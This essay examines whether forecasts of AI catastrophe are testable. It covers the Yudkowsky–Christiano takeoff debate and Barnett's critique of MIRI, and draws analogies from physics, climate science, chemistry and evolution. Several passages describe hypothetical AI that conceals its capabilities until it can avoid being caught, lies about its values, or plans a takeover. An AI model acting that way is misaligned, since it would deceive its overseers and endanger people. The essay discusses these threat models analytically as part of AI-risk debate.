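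Yudkowsky's most serious answer is that an AI's behavior could change suddenly even if its ability to hide what it was doing improved smoothly. An AI that could conceal 95% of what it was doing would expect to get caught, so it would behave very differently from one that could conceal everything. Christiano's economic argument doesn't cover this case, because customers' demand for useful work is no reason to expect attempted coups to increase gradually. But Yudkowsky's argument requires AIs to judge their own limits well. An AI that wrongly thought it could hide would act too early, and people would get the warning he expects them not to get.

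### What would count against Christiano

Christiano's model commits him to forecasts that could prove him wrong. One is that AI will at some point double the speed of AI research. Yudkowsky asked whether a narrow program that helped design a computer chip would fulfill this "prophecy" if researchers could then write a paper in one month instead of two. Christiano said it would only if the entire field moved twice as fast, after allowing for all the practical bottlenecks. He added that if human gatekeepers held things up so badly that this never happened, "I will have been wrong".

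He also named an exception. If people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day changed their minds, he thought a hard takeoff would be very likely, because all the progress they had passed up would arrive at once. His forecast of a smooth path therefore depends on people using AI in research as it becomes available.

Yudkowsky doubted that anybody could measure the speed of AI progress and asked what would go on the vertical axis of a graph. Christiano proposed measuring how quickly the computing power required for a fixed task falls, or how quickly the output from fixed resources improves. For Go, he would plot Elo ratings against time or research spending. These are imperfect measures of research progress, and Yudkowsky didn't think they were obviously relevant to anything important, but two people could make different predictions about them and then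 look up the results.

Yudkowsky's underlying complaint was that a gradualist can always find a smooth curve afterwards. Whatever happens, he wrote, somebody will "nod wisely" and point to earlier systems that foreshadowed the last one. The warning is fair, because a gradualist who says only that there will be some precursor has predicted almost nothing, since even a bomb has a prototype. Christiano avoids the problem when he says which quantity will grow and roughly how fast.

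### Taking credit for other people's surprise

In his comments on *Takeoff speeds*, Yudkowsky wrote that the sort of person who accepts such essays had earlier accepted Hanson's arguments and been surprised by systems such as AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. "Surely to be able to say something like that," Christiano objected, "you need to be making some kind of prediction?"

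This is the practical side of his complaint that Yudkowsky predicted crazy things at the end and none beforehand. AlphaGo is evidence for Yudkowsky's view only if that view implied something about it in advance, even if AlphaGo contradicted someone else's predictions. If it did, Yudkowsky should be able to say what his view implies about the next few years.

Yudkowsky replied in a public comment thread shortly before MIRI released the logs of the debate. He said that in his story, business goes on as usual until the world abruptly starts to end, while in Christiano's, growth continues smoothly until it gradually ends the world. In the near term, he said, both of them extrapolate straight-line trends as long as there are any, because both know how good forecasters work. He added that Christiano cares about how much money people are investing in Intel, a subject in which Yudkowsky has never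 tried to become an expert.

Christiano doubted that he and Yudkowsky agreed about the near future, but he accepted that they might. If they did, he argued, Yudkowsky should not come back in five years and point out how closely the world matched his forecast, because Christiano would have made the same forecast and would deserve the same credit.

He also tried to show that they couldn't really agree. Yudkowsky says that some measure always turns out to have been smooth, but that nobody knows beforehand which one it will be. If that is right, many of the measures people pick in advance should jump, so Yudkowsky should give any particular trend a lower chance of staying smooth than a gradualist does. They could list ten trends today. If the gradualist gave each a 90% chance of staying smooth and Yudkowsky gave each 70%, the gradualist would expect one break and Yudkowsky would expect three.

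Christiano offered to bet on nearly anything, including benchmark scores, investment and the sizes of improvements in research papers. He suggested counting how many of ten quantities would change four times more in one year than in any year before. He guessed that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would grow closer to twofold than tenfold a year. Yudkowsky said his model *permits* large jumps in how many people use machine translation.

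Someone whose model permits a jump isn't wrong if the jump doesn't happen, so he earns little credit if it does, unless he gave it a higher probability than others did. Christiano said the discussion kept getting stuck here because Yudkowsky wasn't giving probabilities over numbers at all.

Yudkowsky declined, saying that long-form writing took stamina he lacked. He invited Christiano to set out his own view of the next five years and let others mark where they disagreed. He argued that if Christiano knew the facts better, he could earn his reputation without an opponent. Christiano answered that most of his disagreements were modest. He said he wasn't claiming a deep secret about the world, only that Yudkowsky was wrong about how often trends break.

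The exchange narrowed the dispute. Christiano would not be very surprised if developers spent $1 billion a year on a technology and its profits then jumped from nothing to $1 billion a year. He would find it crazy if somebody spent $1 billion and then took in $100 billion a year, and crazier still if they spent $100 million and then took over the world. He accepts that new abilities may appear suddenly, but denies that the *first* version of one could be enough to take over the world without years of further work by a giant laboratory.

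Christiano's rule is right about when a theory earns credit, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's view. If that view implies the same events over the next five years as everyone else's, those years are no evidence against it either. One participant in the thread took this position. He suspected that Yudkowsky's model could be used to predict little about the near term, agreed that this left the two sides unequal, and still thought Yudkowsky was right about the outcome.

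### Barnett wants a reason for the exception

Barnett returned to the complaint in the comments under MIRI's strategy announcement of 29 May 2024. He called the sentence about endpoints a cop-out and said it reversed the usual pattern in forecasting "without good reason".

Commenters offered exceptions, beginning with climate, which people can forecast for 2100 although they can't forecast the weather two months ahead. Barnett didn't deny that there are exceptions. He said that people who predict the end of a chemical reaction have strong evidence and well-tested theory to show that it will settle and what it will settle into. He had not yet seen a comparable argument that AI development leads to one particular final state almost regardless of how people develop the technology. Predictable endpoints in other fields therefore don't answer his objection unless somebody shows that AI resembles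 those cases.

He also demanded new predictions. In the comments on MIRI's announcement, he argued that someone whose model of reality supports sweeping claims with high confidence should almost certainly be able to use it to make "novel predictions about the state of the world prior to AI doom". By novel he meant predictions that would help other people test the model. He saw few of these from MIRI. He started from a low probability of catastrophe because past technologies have mostly turned out well, so he wanted more than theory to change his mind.

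To show what he was objecting to, Barnett wrote out MIRI's model as he understood it, while expecting MIRI to dispute the details:

1. Somebody creates a unified agent with its own long-term values, able to lie about them and plan world domination without exposure.
2. It rapidly improves itself until it can do almost anything physically possible.
3. Its values bear almost no relation to the ones its makers tried to instill, so it cares about human welfare "almost literally 0%".
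4. It kills everyone.

His demand for early evidence is more reasonable for some of these steps than for others. Nobody can watch a system cross a threshold of self-improvement before one gets near it. But developers already train AIs, try to instill values in them, and constantly test the results. If step 3 is right about how badly training fails, it would be strange for no sign of the failure to appear until the last moment.

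One commenter replied that Soares, at least, regards his case for a probability above 80% as disjunctive, meaning that several separate routes lead to the bad outcome and not all four steps are needed. That would make the forecast harder to refute by attacking a single step. Barnett's demand would still apply, because someone who believes in several independent routes to disaster has more mechanisms from which to draw early predictions.

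### What an astronomer can say before the impact

Another commenter stated the objection more precisely than Christiano or Barnett had. The commenter wrote that knowing the end of a process doesn't let you predict *arbitrary* things about the middle, but usually allows "some theory-specific predictions about intermediate times". These are predictions that follow from the theory and that people who reject it would not make.

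An astronomer who thinks an asteroid will hit the Earth can generally say where it will appear in the sky on various nights before then, even if she has no idea what color it is. People who predicted early in 2020 that Covid-19 would infect millions within five months also had predictions for the second month, though they couldn't say how hard it would be to make a vaccine. In the commenter's third example, which is about scale rather than time, anyone who can predict that a nuclear war would kill billions has a pretty good explanation of how a single bomb would kill millions.

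Suppose the epidemic has 1,000 cases today and a forecaster expects steady exponential growth to 10 million in five months. That is a 10,000-fold increase. Two months is two-fifths of the time, so by then cases should have grown by 10,000 to the power of 0.4, or about 40-fold, to roughly 40,000. If there are still only 2,000 cases after two months, we can tell that something is wrong with the forecast three months before its end date.

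These forecasters can predict what happens along the way because the cause of the final outcome is already operating. Gravity pulls on the asteroid throughout its approach, and the virus is already spreading from person to person. The asteroid's color has nothing to do with its orbit, so failing to predict it doesn't weaken an astronomer's forecast. We can therefore ask which parts of Yudkowsky's argument describe something that is already happening.

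We learn little about runaway self-improvement by a superhuman mind from a year without signs of it, because ordinary chatbots aren't undergoing that process. But developers are already training models, so we can test claims about training now. If present methods don't reliably install the intended aims, developers should keep finding unintended ones as their models become more capable, especially in situations unlike training. Someone who trusts present methods more would expect those failures to diminish. The prediction is therefore specific to the theory, and it is clearest for models too weak to hide their aims. Soares makes this kind of argument from chatbots that encourage psychotic users, but he was explaining behavior people had already seen. By Christiano's rule, he would earn more credit for predicting the next such failure.

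By this test, some of the predictions gradualists ask for seem irrelevant, like the color of the asteroid. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting misaligned AI imply nothing about the revenue of translation companies. But his separate claim that there will be no AI-driven boom before the end is about the economy, so economic forecasts are a fair test of it.

### Forecasts that gave no warning

The commenter said only that true theories *usually* allow such predictions, and some clearly don't. Leonardo was right about flight, though he couldn't use his guess to predict the order in which inventors would solve the problems. But he had seen birds fly. The extinction claim has no comparable example, because nobody has seen a superintelligence kill its makers.

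The lottery ticket is a harder case for the gradualists. Someone who says that your ticket will lose can't tell you anything about the days before the draw, but you should still believe them, because the odds follow from the rules and people have watched many other tickets lose. Our trust in the forecast comes from other lotteries rather than from events leading up to this draw. The same is largely true of the astronomer's forecast, which relies on a law of gravity that astronomers had already tested on thousands of other objects.

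So the gradualist rule is too strict if it means that a theory must be tested on the very process it describes, since it could earn trust by succeeding elsewhere. Yudkowsky's defenders sometimes appeal to theories with a wider record, such as expected utility theory, which describes an agent that weighs each possible result by its value and its probability. In a 2021 debate, Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, disagreed about whether this theory makes any nontrivial predictions, with Yudkowsky leaning towards yes and Ngo towards no. Even if Yudkowsky was right, the theory's success elsewhere could support the whole forecast only if the theory also covered which aims training produces, and it is mainly about how an agent pursues the aims it has.

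A theory that predicts a sharp threshold should still make predictions we can check before reaching it. Yudkowsky likes to point out that the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, was almost but not quite critical an hour before it was critical. It produced next to no power beforehand, so a graph of its output would have given no warning. But Enrico Fermi's team knew from their theory what else to measure. They measured the neutrons as workers added each layer of the pile, and used the readings to predict roughly which layer would start the chain reaction. Yudkowsky hasn't offered an equivalent for AI, which would be a measurement, taken now, that moves towards a known value as a system approaches the threshold.

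A commenter somewhat less pessimistic than Yudkowsky predicted that somebody would invent a fairly safe AI, able to do many office jobs, before anyone invented a really deadly one. But he doubted that being right would make anyone take his fears more seriously. He had a point, because Christiano expects much the same thing, and so do people who expect no catastrophe at all. Another participant said his own view implied that the field would continue to lack a clear theory of alignment. People on every side would probably predict that too. A prediction can earn one side trust only if the other side would bet against it, which rules out most of what the two camps say about the next few years.

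### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who considers his views similar to MIRI's but less extreme, objected to the word "unfalsifiable". He argued in the same comments that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If MIRI's theory and Barnett's predict the same observations until the end, neither can be tested against the other, and Barnett's is just as unfalsifiable as MIRI's. Kokotajlo's view was that Barnett could still prefer his own theory, but should say that his preference rests on his priors and that he doesn't expect anything to change his mind.

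Kokotajlo is right that a theory doesn't become false because nobody can test it yet. But if the two theories make the same predictions about everything before the end, nothing that has happened so far can have raised MIRI's confidence above the level its arguments alone gave it. Barnett can cite the good record of past technologies as evidence for his starting point, and MIRI can reply that those technologies didn't think. That is a disagreement about priors, and it doesn't give anyone who isn't already convinced a reason to be nearly certain.

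Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that an observation can raise your confidence in a theory only if the theory made that observation more likely, in which case the opposite observation would have lowered your confidence. If people at MIRI have become more pessimistic because of what language models did, then their theory made predictions about language models, and those predictions could have failed. In his experience, MIRI's sympathizers deny this. Someone replied that a mathematician can learn a new fact overnight without observing anything. Turner agreed and said he had meant only confidence that comes from empirical evidence.

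Barnett didn't apply the label to Kokotajlo, who had published many detailed forecasts of the next several years. His example shows that a person can fear roughly what MIRI fears and still commit to a forecast of the path. But a good forecasting record wouldn't necessarily confirm the fear. If Kokotajlo correctly predicts how quickly AI learns to write software, he has shown that he understands AI progress, but not that he understands what the AI will want.

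In their reply to the book, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu called the theory "functionally unfalsifiable", and the word "functionally" answers part of Kokotajlo's objection. They can grant that a superintelligence would settle the question. They complain that people have to decide whether to halt AI development before then, and so far the theory has given them nothing to check. This complaint matters most for readers who need near-certainty before they will support a halt. It matters little for Quirk, who would also want a halt at much lower odds.

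Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes a gradual scenario but finds the early uses of AI harder to predict than its long-run consequences, the reverse of the usual pattern in forecasting. These views are consistent because which product succeeds first can depend on a regulator's decision or the price of chips that year, and neither matters much to what the world would be like once machines could do nearly all the work.

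## What physics shows about predictable ends

To decide whether AI development has a predictable end, we need to know what processes with predictable ends have in common. Both sides take most of their examples from physics and chemistry, where we can work out why a forecast succeeds or fails.

Yudkowsky and Soares use physics to make their confidence seem ordinary. In a passage quoted by Quirk, they write that half of it is like the ice cube, because "we know where almost all paths lead". Quirk likes the passage but complains that it hints at the certainty of a natural law. Whether a forecast about AI deserves anything like that certainty depends on what makes the ice cube predictable.

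### An ice cube in hot water

Suppose you drop 20 g of ice at 0 °C into 200 g of water at 80 °C, in a glass that loses no heat. Melting a gram of ice takes about 334 joules, and warming a gram of water by one degree takes about 4.18. The hot water must give up exactly as much heat as the ice takes in, so the final temperature T satisfies

200 × 4.18 × (80 − T) = 20 × 334 + 20 × 4.18 × T

and T is about 65 °C. The equation doesn't mention where the cube landed or whether anyone stirred. Energy can't appear or vanish, so the total is the same on every path.

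Energy alone doesn't explain why the ice melts, since the total would also stay the same if the ice stayed frozen and the water stayed hot. The rest of the explanation is entropy, which measures how many arrangements of the molecules would look the same to us. Melting the cube and mixing the water raises the entropy by about 7.3 joules per kelvin, which multiplies the number of possible arrangements by a 1 followed by about 2 × 10^23 zeros. The molecules' paths don't matter because practically all of them lead to a glass of water at 65 °C.

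We can use the same law to work out when the forecast would be wrong. If you used 250 g of ice, the water could melt only about 200 g before it reached 0 °C, and the remaining 50 g would stay frozen. Someone who knew only that ice melts in hot water would expect all of it to melt.

The ice cube seems to have an unpredictable path and a predictable end mainly because we ask about molecules on the path and about temperature at the end. Nobody can predict where a given molecule will be after one minute or at the end. The average water temperature is predictable at the end and fairly predictable after one minute, when it must be somewhere between 80 and 65 °C. The final temperature is only modestly easier to predict, because it doesn't depend on the shape of the cube or the stirring.

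### One atom, one minute and one hour

A commenter in the 2024 exchange gave a better example, a single radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute. Its chance of surviving for t minutes is (1/2)^t. A forecaster asked whether the atom will have decayed by then does best by picking the more likely answer.

| Time | Chance that the atom survives | Chance that the best guess is right |
|---|---|---|
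| 1 second | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| 1 minute | 50% | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| 10 minutes | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 hour | about 10^-18 | almost exactly 100% |

Here the question is the same at every time, and the end is easier to predict than the middle. The forecaster is nearly certain about the start, can do no better than chance a minute in, and is nearly certain again about the end. So someone can coherently be unsure of the next few years and sure of the long run.

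The forecast works because decay is an absorbing state, which a process can enter but not leave, and because the atom's chance of decaying in the next minute never falls. Suppose instead that the atom's decay rate halved each minute. It would have a 50% chance of surviving the first minute, a 71% chance of surviving the second if it got that far, then 84% for the third, and so on. Multiplying all these chances together gives a 25% chance that the atom never decays, so a forecaster could be at most 75% sure that it would.

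A radioactive atom's chance of decaying in the next year doesn't fall as it ages, but the risk from a dangerous technology sometimes falls as people learn to handle it. Anyone who argues that disaster must come eventually because there is some risk every year therefore has to show that the risk won't fall quickly.

The forecaster also needs the half-life. If it were a million years instead of a minute, the atom would almost certainly still be there after an hour. Physicists can't predict when a single atom will decay, but they can predict that about 500 out of 1,000 will be left after a minute, give or take 16 or so. They measure half-lives by watching large numbers of identical atoms, and there is no comparable sample of civilizations that have built superintelligence.

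### Weather, climate and Lorenz's two kinds of prediction

The climate example from the same exchange depends on a difference between weather and climate that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz explained in a paper for a 1974 conference in Stockholm.

Weather forecasts fail because nearly identical states of the atmosphere develop into very different ones. According to Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, details too small to observe cause temperature errors of about one degree within a day or so, and these errors then double roughly every three days. At that rate, an error of 1° on day 1 would reach 8° by day 10, though the growth slows as the forecast becomes no better than a guess. Lorenz put the absolute limit for day-to-day forecasts at a few weeks.

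Climate is the statistics of weather over a long period, and Lorenz distinguished two kinds of prediction about it. A prediction of the first kind says how those statistics will change over time, for example whether the next century will be colder than this one. A prediction of the second kind says how the climate would differ under some other condition, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the air. Lorenz noted that the carbon dioxide prediction would become one of the first kind only if somebody also predicted that the concentration would double.

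The conditional in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a prediction of the second kind. Climate science shows that such predictions can be respectable, but also that turning one into a forecast for 2100 requires assumptions about emissions in every decade until then. One participant in the 2024 exchange made this point against the climate example, and another doubted that anyone can predict the climate in 2100, because fusion power, geoengineering or AI might change it.

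The gradualists' main reply was that a climate forecast for 2100 almost always comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. They are right, because the carbon dioxide that will warm the planet in 2100 is already accumulating and trapping heat, so a model has to simulate the earlier warming to produce the later warming. One participant added that the contrast between weather and climate is a contrast between single values and averages. The ice cube example relies on the same contrast. The fair comparison is between the climate in 2040 and the climate in 2100, and the nearer date is easier to predict, as usual.

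Defenders of endpoint predictions can still use climate to show that the direction of a change can become easier to predict further ahead, as long as a known cause keeps pushing the same way. In early April, you can be very sure that July in New York will be warmer than April, but not that next Tuesday will be warmer than today. The sun's warming effect grows over those months, while the random variation in temperature stays about the same size.

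A system may also have more than one possible climate. Lorenz called a system transitive if its long-run statistics are always the same, and intransitive if two or more climates are possible and each would last forever. In an intransitive system, even perfect knowledge of the conditions wouldn't tell you which climate you will get, and Lorenz wrote that it may be a matter of chance. In 1975 he didn't know which type the Earth was. He later argued in *Can chaos and intransitivity lead to interannual variability?* that it is probably not intransitive, because the changing seasons keep breaking up any established circulation.

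Knowing a system's attractor, the state or set of states it moves towards from many starting points, may not be enough to predict where it ends up either. *Weather, Climate and the Nature of Predictability* describes the attractor of Lorenz's simplified weather equations as having two lobes. A forecaster who knows this attractor knows that the system will be on one lobe or the other, but in the long run doesn't know which.

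Lorenz also concluded that the easier it is to predict the climate of the first kind, the harder it is to predict the climate of the second kind. If the next century is predictable because the oceans or ice sheets will hold the climate near its present state, that century is a poor sample of what the system does in the long run. This supports Yudkowsky's refusal to be reassured by a run of quiet years, but not any particular view about what follows them.

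### A date for the collapse of an ocean current

One commenter used the Gulf Stream as an example of how the far future can be easier to predict than the near future. The commenter wrote that it was projected to collapse between now and 2095, with a median date of 2050. On that projection, it would have about a 60% chance of still being there in 2040 and less than a 5% chance in 2100, so the commenter called 2040 "literally less predictable".

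The arithmetic is sound and takes the same form as the atom's, but the oceanography has held up badly. One problem is that the Gulf Stream is only part of a larger system, as van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) explain in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*. That system is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, or AMOC, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth.

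The commenter's figures match those of Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), who used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 to estimate when the circulation would tip in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*. ICCI's *Continued High Emissions Increase Risk of AMOC Collapse Between 2025-2095* (2023) gives their central estimate as 2050. The Ditlevsens later corrected the range to 2037–2109, which extends past the year the commenter was confident about.

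A much more serious problem is that the method assumes there will be a collapse. Morr, Boers and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, point out that the Ditlevsens' equation contains a tipping point whatever numbers one puts into it. Fitting it to data can therefore give a date for the circulation's collapse but can't rule one out. Morr and colleagues replaced it with a slightly more general equation that allows either a collapse or a smooth decline. The new equation fitted the temperature record at least as well, and its best fit had no collapse.

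Morr and colleagues then used the new equation to generate 1,000 artificial temperature records in which the circulation never tips, and ran the original method on them. It still produced collapse dates, clustered around the middle of this century. When they kept the original equation but removed a term that steered the estimate, the 95% range ran from 2042 to 2834, or to 5108 with an improved version of the code. They argue that no one can predict the date of a collapse from this record, though they don't deny that the circulation could collapse.

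Other researchers disagree about the outcome itself. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (Mehling, Bellomo and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the current-generation models in the last UN climate assessment showed an abrupt collapse of the Atlantic circulation this century, a finding the assessment gave medium confidence. In the paper's own simulations up to 2300, meltwater made the circulation much weaker, but not abruptly or irreversibly. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) records that 61 specialists who met in June 2026 broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms, but broadly disagreed about whether it can or will tip. The commenter's example therefore now supports the opposite point, because experts are surer that the circulation will weaken than they are about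 how it will end up.

The ending may even depend on the path. van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change*, raised carbon dioxide in a climate model to about four times its pre-industrial level at three different speeds:

- At 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation was still stable at 5.5 °C of warming.
- At 2.5 parts per million a year, close to the present rate, it collapsed at about 2 °C.
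- At 5 parts per million a year, it also collapsed at about 2 °C.

SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026) quotes Dijkstra's explanation that under faster warming "the ocean simply can't keep up". The result comes from one model, and the team had added fresh water to the Atlantic to offset the model's tendency to make the circulation too stable. They leave open whether the circulation would eventually recover. But the result is a clear example of a physical system whose end can't be predicted from the final level of the cause alone, because the speed of the change matters too.

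### Diamonds and other unfinished reactions

Chemists can often use tables to calculate the stable end of a reaction, its equilibrium, without knowing anything about the steps. The commenter who mentioned the atom also made this point, and added that the unstable states in between can be hard even to observe. Barnett accepted that chemists can predict the equilibrium, but he could have objected that the equilibrium can be a poor guide to what happens.

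At room temperature and normal pressure, carbon is more stable as graphite than as diamond. By thermodynamics, diamonds should therefore turn into graphite, but some are more than three billion years old and still haven't done so.

Diamond lasts at room temperature because its atoms have to break strong bonds before they can settle into graphite, and they rarely have enough energy to do it. The share of attempts that succeed is roughly e^(−E/RT), where E is the height of this energy barrier, T is the absolute temperature and R is a constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. With a barrier of 700,000 joules per mole, about what experiments suggest, the share at room temperature is around 10^-123. An atom in a crystal makes perhaps 10^13 attempts a second, so the change would take far longer than the age of the universe. At 2,000 °C the share rises to about 10^-16, and an atom gets over the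 barrier every twenty minutes or so. Diamond heated that much without oxygen does turn into graphite.

A forecaster who predicted in the Stone Age that diamonds would become graphite would have been right about the equilibrium, but the change is so slow that no one would ever see it happen.

Some reactions have two possible products, and the conditions decide which one you get. When hydrogen bromide reacts with butadiene, a molecule with four carbon atoms in a row, the bromine ends up on either the second carbon or the fourth:

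| Temperature of the reaction | Bromine on the second carbon | Bromine on the fourth carbon |
|---|---|---|
| −80 °C | about 80% | about 20% |
| 40 °C | about 15% | about 85% |

The first product forms faster, but the second is more stable. At low temperatures, the bromine stays where it first attached, which chemists call kinetic control. At higher temperatures, it keeps detaching and reattaching until the more stable product dominates, which they call thermodynamic control.

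If you warm the cold mixture to 40 °C, it changes into the warm one, so the result no longer depends on how the mixture was made. If you cool the warm mixture to −80 °C, it stays as it is. Two flasks at −80 °C, made from the same ingredients, can therefore hold nearly opposite mixtures, however long they are left. Chemists can explain the yields only because they studied the middle of the reaction, where the bromine attaches to a short-lived charged fragment that can accept it in two places.

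### A pile of uranium and graphite

Yudkowsky used his nuclear example for a different purpose, to answer Christiano's argument that before any AI is great at self-improvement, another will be mediocre at it (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Raising the neutron multiplication factor by 0.2%, from 0.999 to 1.001, results in nearly 500 million times as many neutrons after 10,000 generations.

On 2 December 1942, Fermi ordered a control rod pulled another twelve inches out of Chicago Pile-1 and announced that this time the radioactivity would keep climbing and not level off. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the neutron multiplication factor had reached 1.0006. The radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold before Fermi shut the pile down.

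The neutron count had levelled off before because uranium constantly releases a few stray neutrons. When the factor k is below 1, these build up to a steady level proportional to 1/(1 − k), which is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. At k = 1 there is no steady level. As k approaches 1, the level rises faster and faster, but its inverse falls in a straight line to zero. Fermi's team could therefore estimate roughly where the threshold lay by plotting the inverse of readings taken layer by layer.

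A second threshold lay just above the first, at a factor of about 1.0065. At 1.0006, the factor in Fermi's pile, one doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so each generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average. That is slow for neutrons, because about 0.65% of them come out seconds late, from the decaying fragments of split atoms. As long as the reaction depends on these delayed neutrons to keep going, people have time to respond. Above the second threshold, the reaction can sustain itself without them and grows far too fast for anybody to stop.

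All this is good evidence that a gradual change can have a sudden effect, and Christiano can't rule out such thresholds just by saying that technology usually improves in small steps. But the pile is an analogy for how AI develops rather than where it ends up, because crossing the threshold didn't determine what happened next. Fermi ran the pile for 28 minutes and turned it off. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if he had left it running overnight, the graphite would have caught fire or the uranium would have melted. The multiplication factor can't be used to predict how a runaway reaction ends, since on paper the neutrons would go on multiplying forever.

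The analogy with AI is also loose. A commenter on the debate objected that a nuclear pile has two separate quantities, the amount of uranium and the number of neutrons. The uranium sets the factor by which the neutrons multiply, and their multiplying doesn't change that factor. A simple model of self-improvement has only intelligence, which would have to both set the factor and multiply. The commenter thought a closer comparison was fire, which either has enough heat to keep itself going or dies out.

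The atomic bomb's sudden arrival as a weapon is a different case from the pile, though the two are easy to confuse. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as potent. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, argues that this jump had little to do with critical thresholds, since chemical explosives also work by chain reactions. She attributes it to the switch to a naturally far more concentrated energy source, with no source of intermediate concentration available, and saw no obvious equivalent in AI.

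Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Fermi avoided disaster because he understood the physics in advance, and that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. This is a strong reason to be careful with AI, but it also weakens the case for a confident forecast, because Fermi's understanding is what made his prediction trustworthy. Even predictions based on good physics are sometimes wrong. The Castle Bravo bomb test had three times its expected yield because its designers had wrongly assumed that lithium-7 was inert.

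### One trapdoor or two

A toy model shows how the atom differs from the flasks. A counter starts in the middle of a track, with a trapdoor ten steps to the left and a wall ten steps to the right. Each turn, it moves one step left or right at random. If the wall blocks a step, the counter stays where it is. Once it reaches the trapdoor, it falls through and can't return.

The counter will eventually fall through the trapdoor with probability 1, however the steps are weighted, as long as it can always move left. The weighting affects only the waiting time. If the chance of a step to the left is 0.55, the counter lasts about 95 steps on average, compared with 310 at 0.5 and about 2,500 at 0.45. When a system has one absorbing state and can't avoid it forever, a forecaster can be certain of the end while knowing nothing about the path and very little about the date.

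Now replace the wall with a second trapdoor, so that there is one ten steps away on each side. The counter is still certain to fall, but the forecaster now has to say where. If each step goes left with probability p, the chance of ending on the left is

p^10 / (p^10 + (1 − p)^10).

Suppose a random walk starts 10 steps from each of two endpoints and moves right with probability p at each step. It reaches the right endpoint first about 88% of the time if p = 0.55, and about 12% of the time if p = 0.45. This difference in p reverses the likely ending, though you would need to watch hundreds of steps to detect it.

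The two-trapdoor model can support Yudkowsky's view as well as the gradualists'. If the trapdoors are 50 steps away instead of ten, a 0.55 chance of stepping left gives more than a 99.99% chance of ending on the left. The result is nearly certain even though each step is close to a coin toss, because a small steady bias adds up over a long path. This is the best physical picture of Yudkowsky's claim about AI, but it requires the forecaster to know which way the bias points and that it will stay that way.

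A counter that moves at random also shows when the path is worth watching. If there is only one trapdoor, the counter's position helps predict when it will fall but not where. Suppose instead there are two trapdoors, ten steps to the left and right of the start, and each step is equally likely to go either way. The counter starts with a 50% chance of falling through the left trapdoor, and once it is five steps to the left, that chance is 75%. People who think AI could end up in more than one place therefore have good reason to study the years in between, much more than people who think only one ending is possible.

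### Which of the conditions hold for AI

The examples suggest four conditions for predicting an end without the path:

- **One attractor.** The paths have to lead to the same end. The butadiene reaction fails here when it is cold.
- **No lasting barrier.** The process has to be able to get there. Diamond fails.
- **A known timescale.** Otherwise "eventually" might mean an hour or longer than the age of the universe.
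- **An established law.** Somebody has to have tested the rule on other cases, as physicists have with melting and decay.

The claim that somebody will build superintelligence if nobody stops them comes closest to meeting these conditions. Many groups are trying, the rewards are large, and a discovery is hard to undo, so the arrival of superintelligence resembles the decay of an atom with an unknown half-life. Whether there is a lasting barrier depends on what people do, and MIRI is campaigning to create one. Yudkowsky and Soares's conditional forecast avoids the questions of whether there will be a barrier and when superintelligence will arrive, but they still need some idea of how long the consequences would take.

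The claims about control and extinction have weaker support. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so there is no established law of how one behaves. AI developers do have scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy at predicting text to the computing power and data used in training. Those laws describe the path of AI development and don't predict what goals a model will have.

Yudkowsky argues for a single attractor on the grounds that minds with very different aims would all keep improving and gathering resources. The argument is serious, but it has been tested far less than the physics that predicts an ice cube will melt. Extinction is an absorbing state, since nobody comes back from it, but that doesn't show it is the only one.

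Barnett's request for an argument that AI has a single equilibrium is therefore fair. He added that proving some equilibrium exists wouldn't be enough, because one would still have to show that all humans die in it. That is also fair, because in the ice-cube calculation the law that guarantees an end state also gives its temperature.

The conditions apply equally to Barnett's own forecast that AI able to replace human workers is inevitable. The forecast assumes that no law, treaty or public refusal could be a lasting barrier, but diamond shows that something can remain in a less stable state for a very long time.

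## What evolution shows about predictable ends

Both sides of the dispute also argue from biology, because the many predictable ends in physics don't involve minds. Natural selection has produced many minds, including ours.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that selection for reproduction produced people who care about much besides reproduction, so training an AI towards one aim might leave it with other aims too. This argument concerns what a superintelligence would do, and therefore the endpoint. Yudkowsky also points out that a modest change to an ape's brain eventually led to spaceships, so a modest change to an AI might matter just as much. This second argument mostly concerns the path, and either argument could be wrong without weakening the other.

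### Selected for children, fond of ice cream

A gene spreads when its carriers leave more copies of it than their rivals leave of theirs, through their own young or through relatives they help. Biologists call this inclusive fitness. In his 2007 essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagined beings who care only about inclusive fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce and would give up candy as soon as it began to hurt their fitness, whereas real people invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners.

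In his interview with Greenberg, Soares applied his argument about chatbots to early humans. Either they cared about reproducing, or they cared about other things that happened to lead to children at the time. Both theories predict that cleverer humans would have more children, so nobody could have told which was right from the number of children people had. People gorging on honeycomb might have hinted at the second theory. The two make clearly different predictions only once people have technology. If humans really cared about reproducing, Soares said, they would now compete for places in sperm banks as hard as they compete over higher education.

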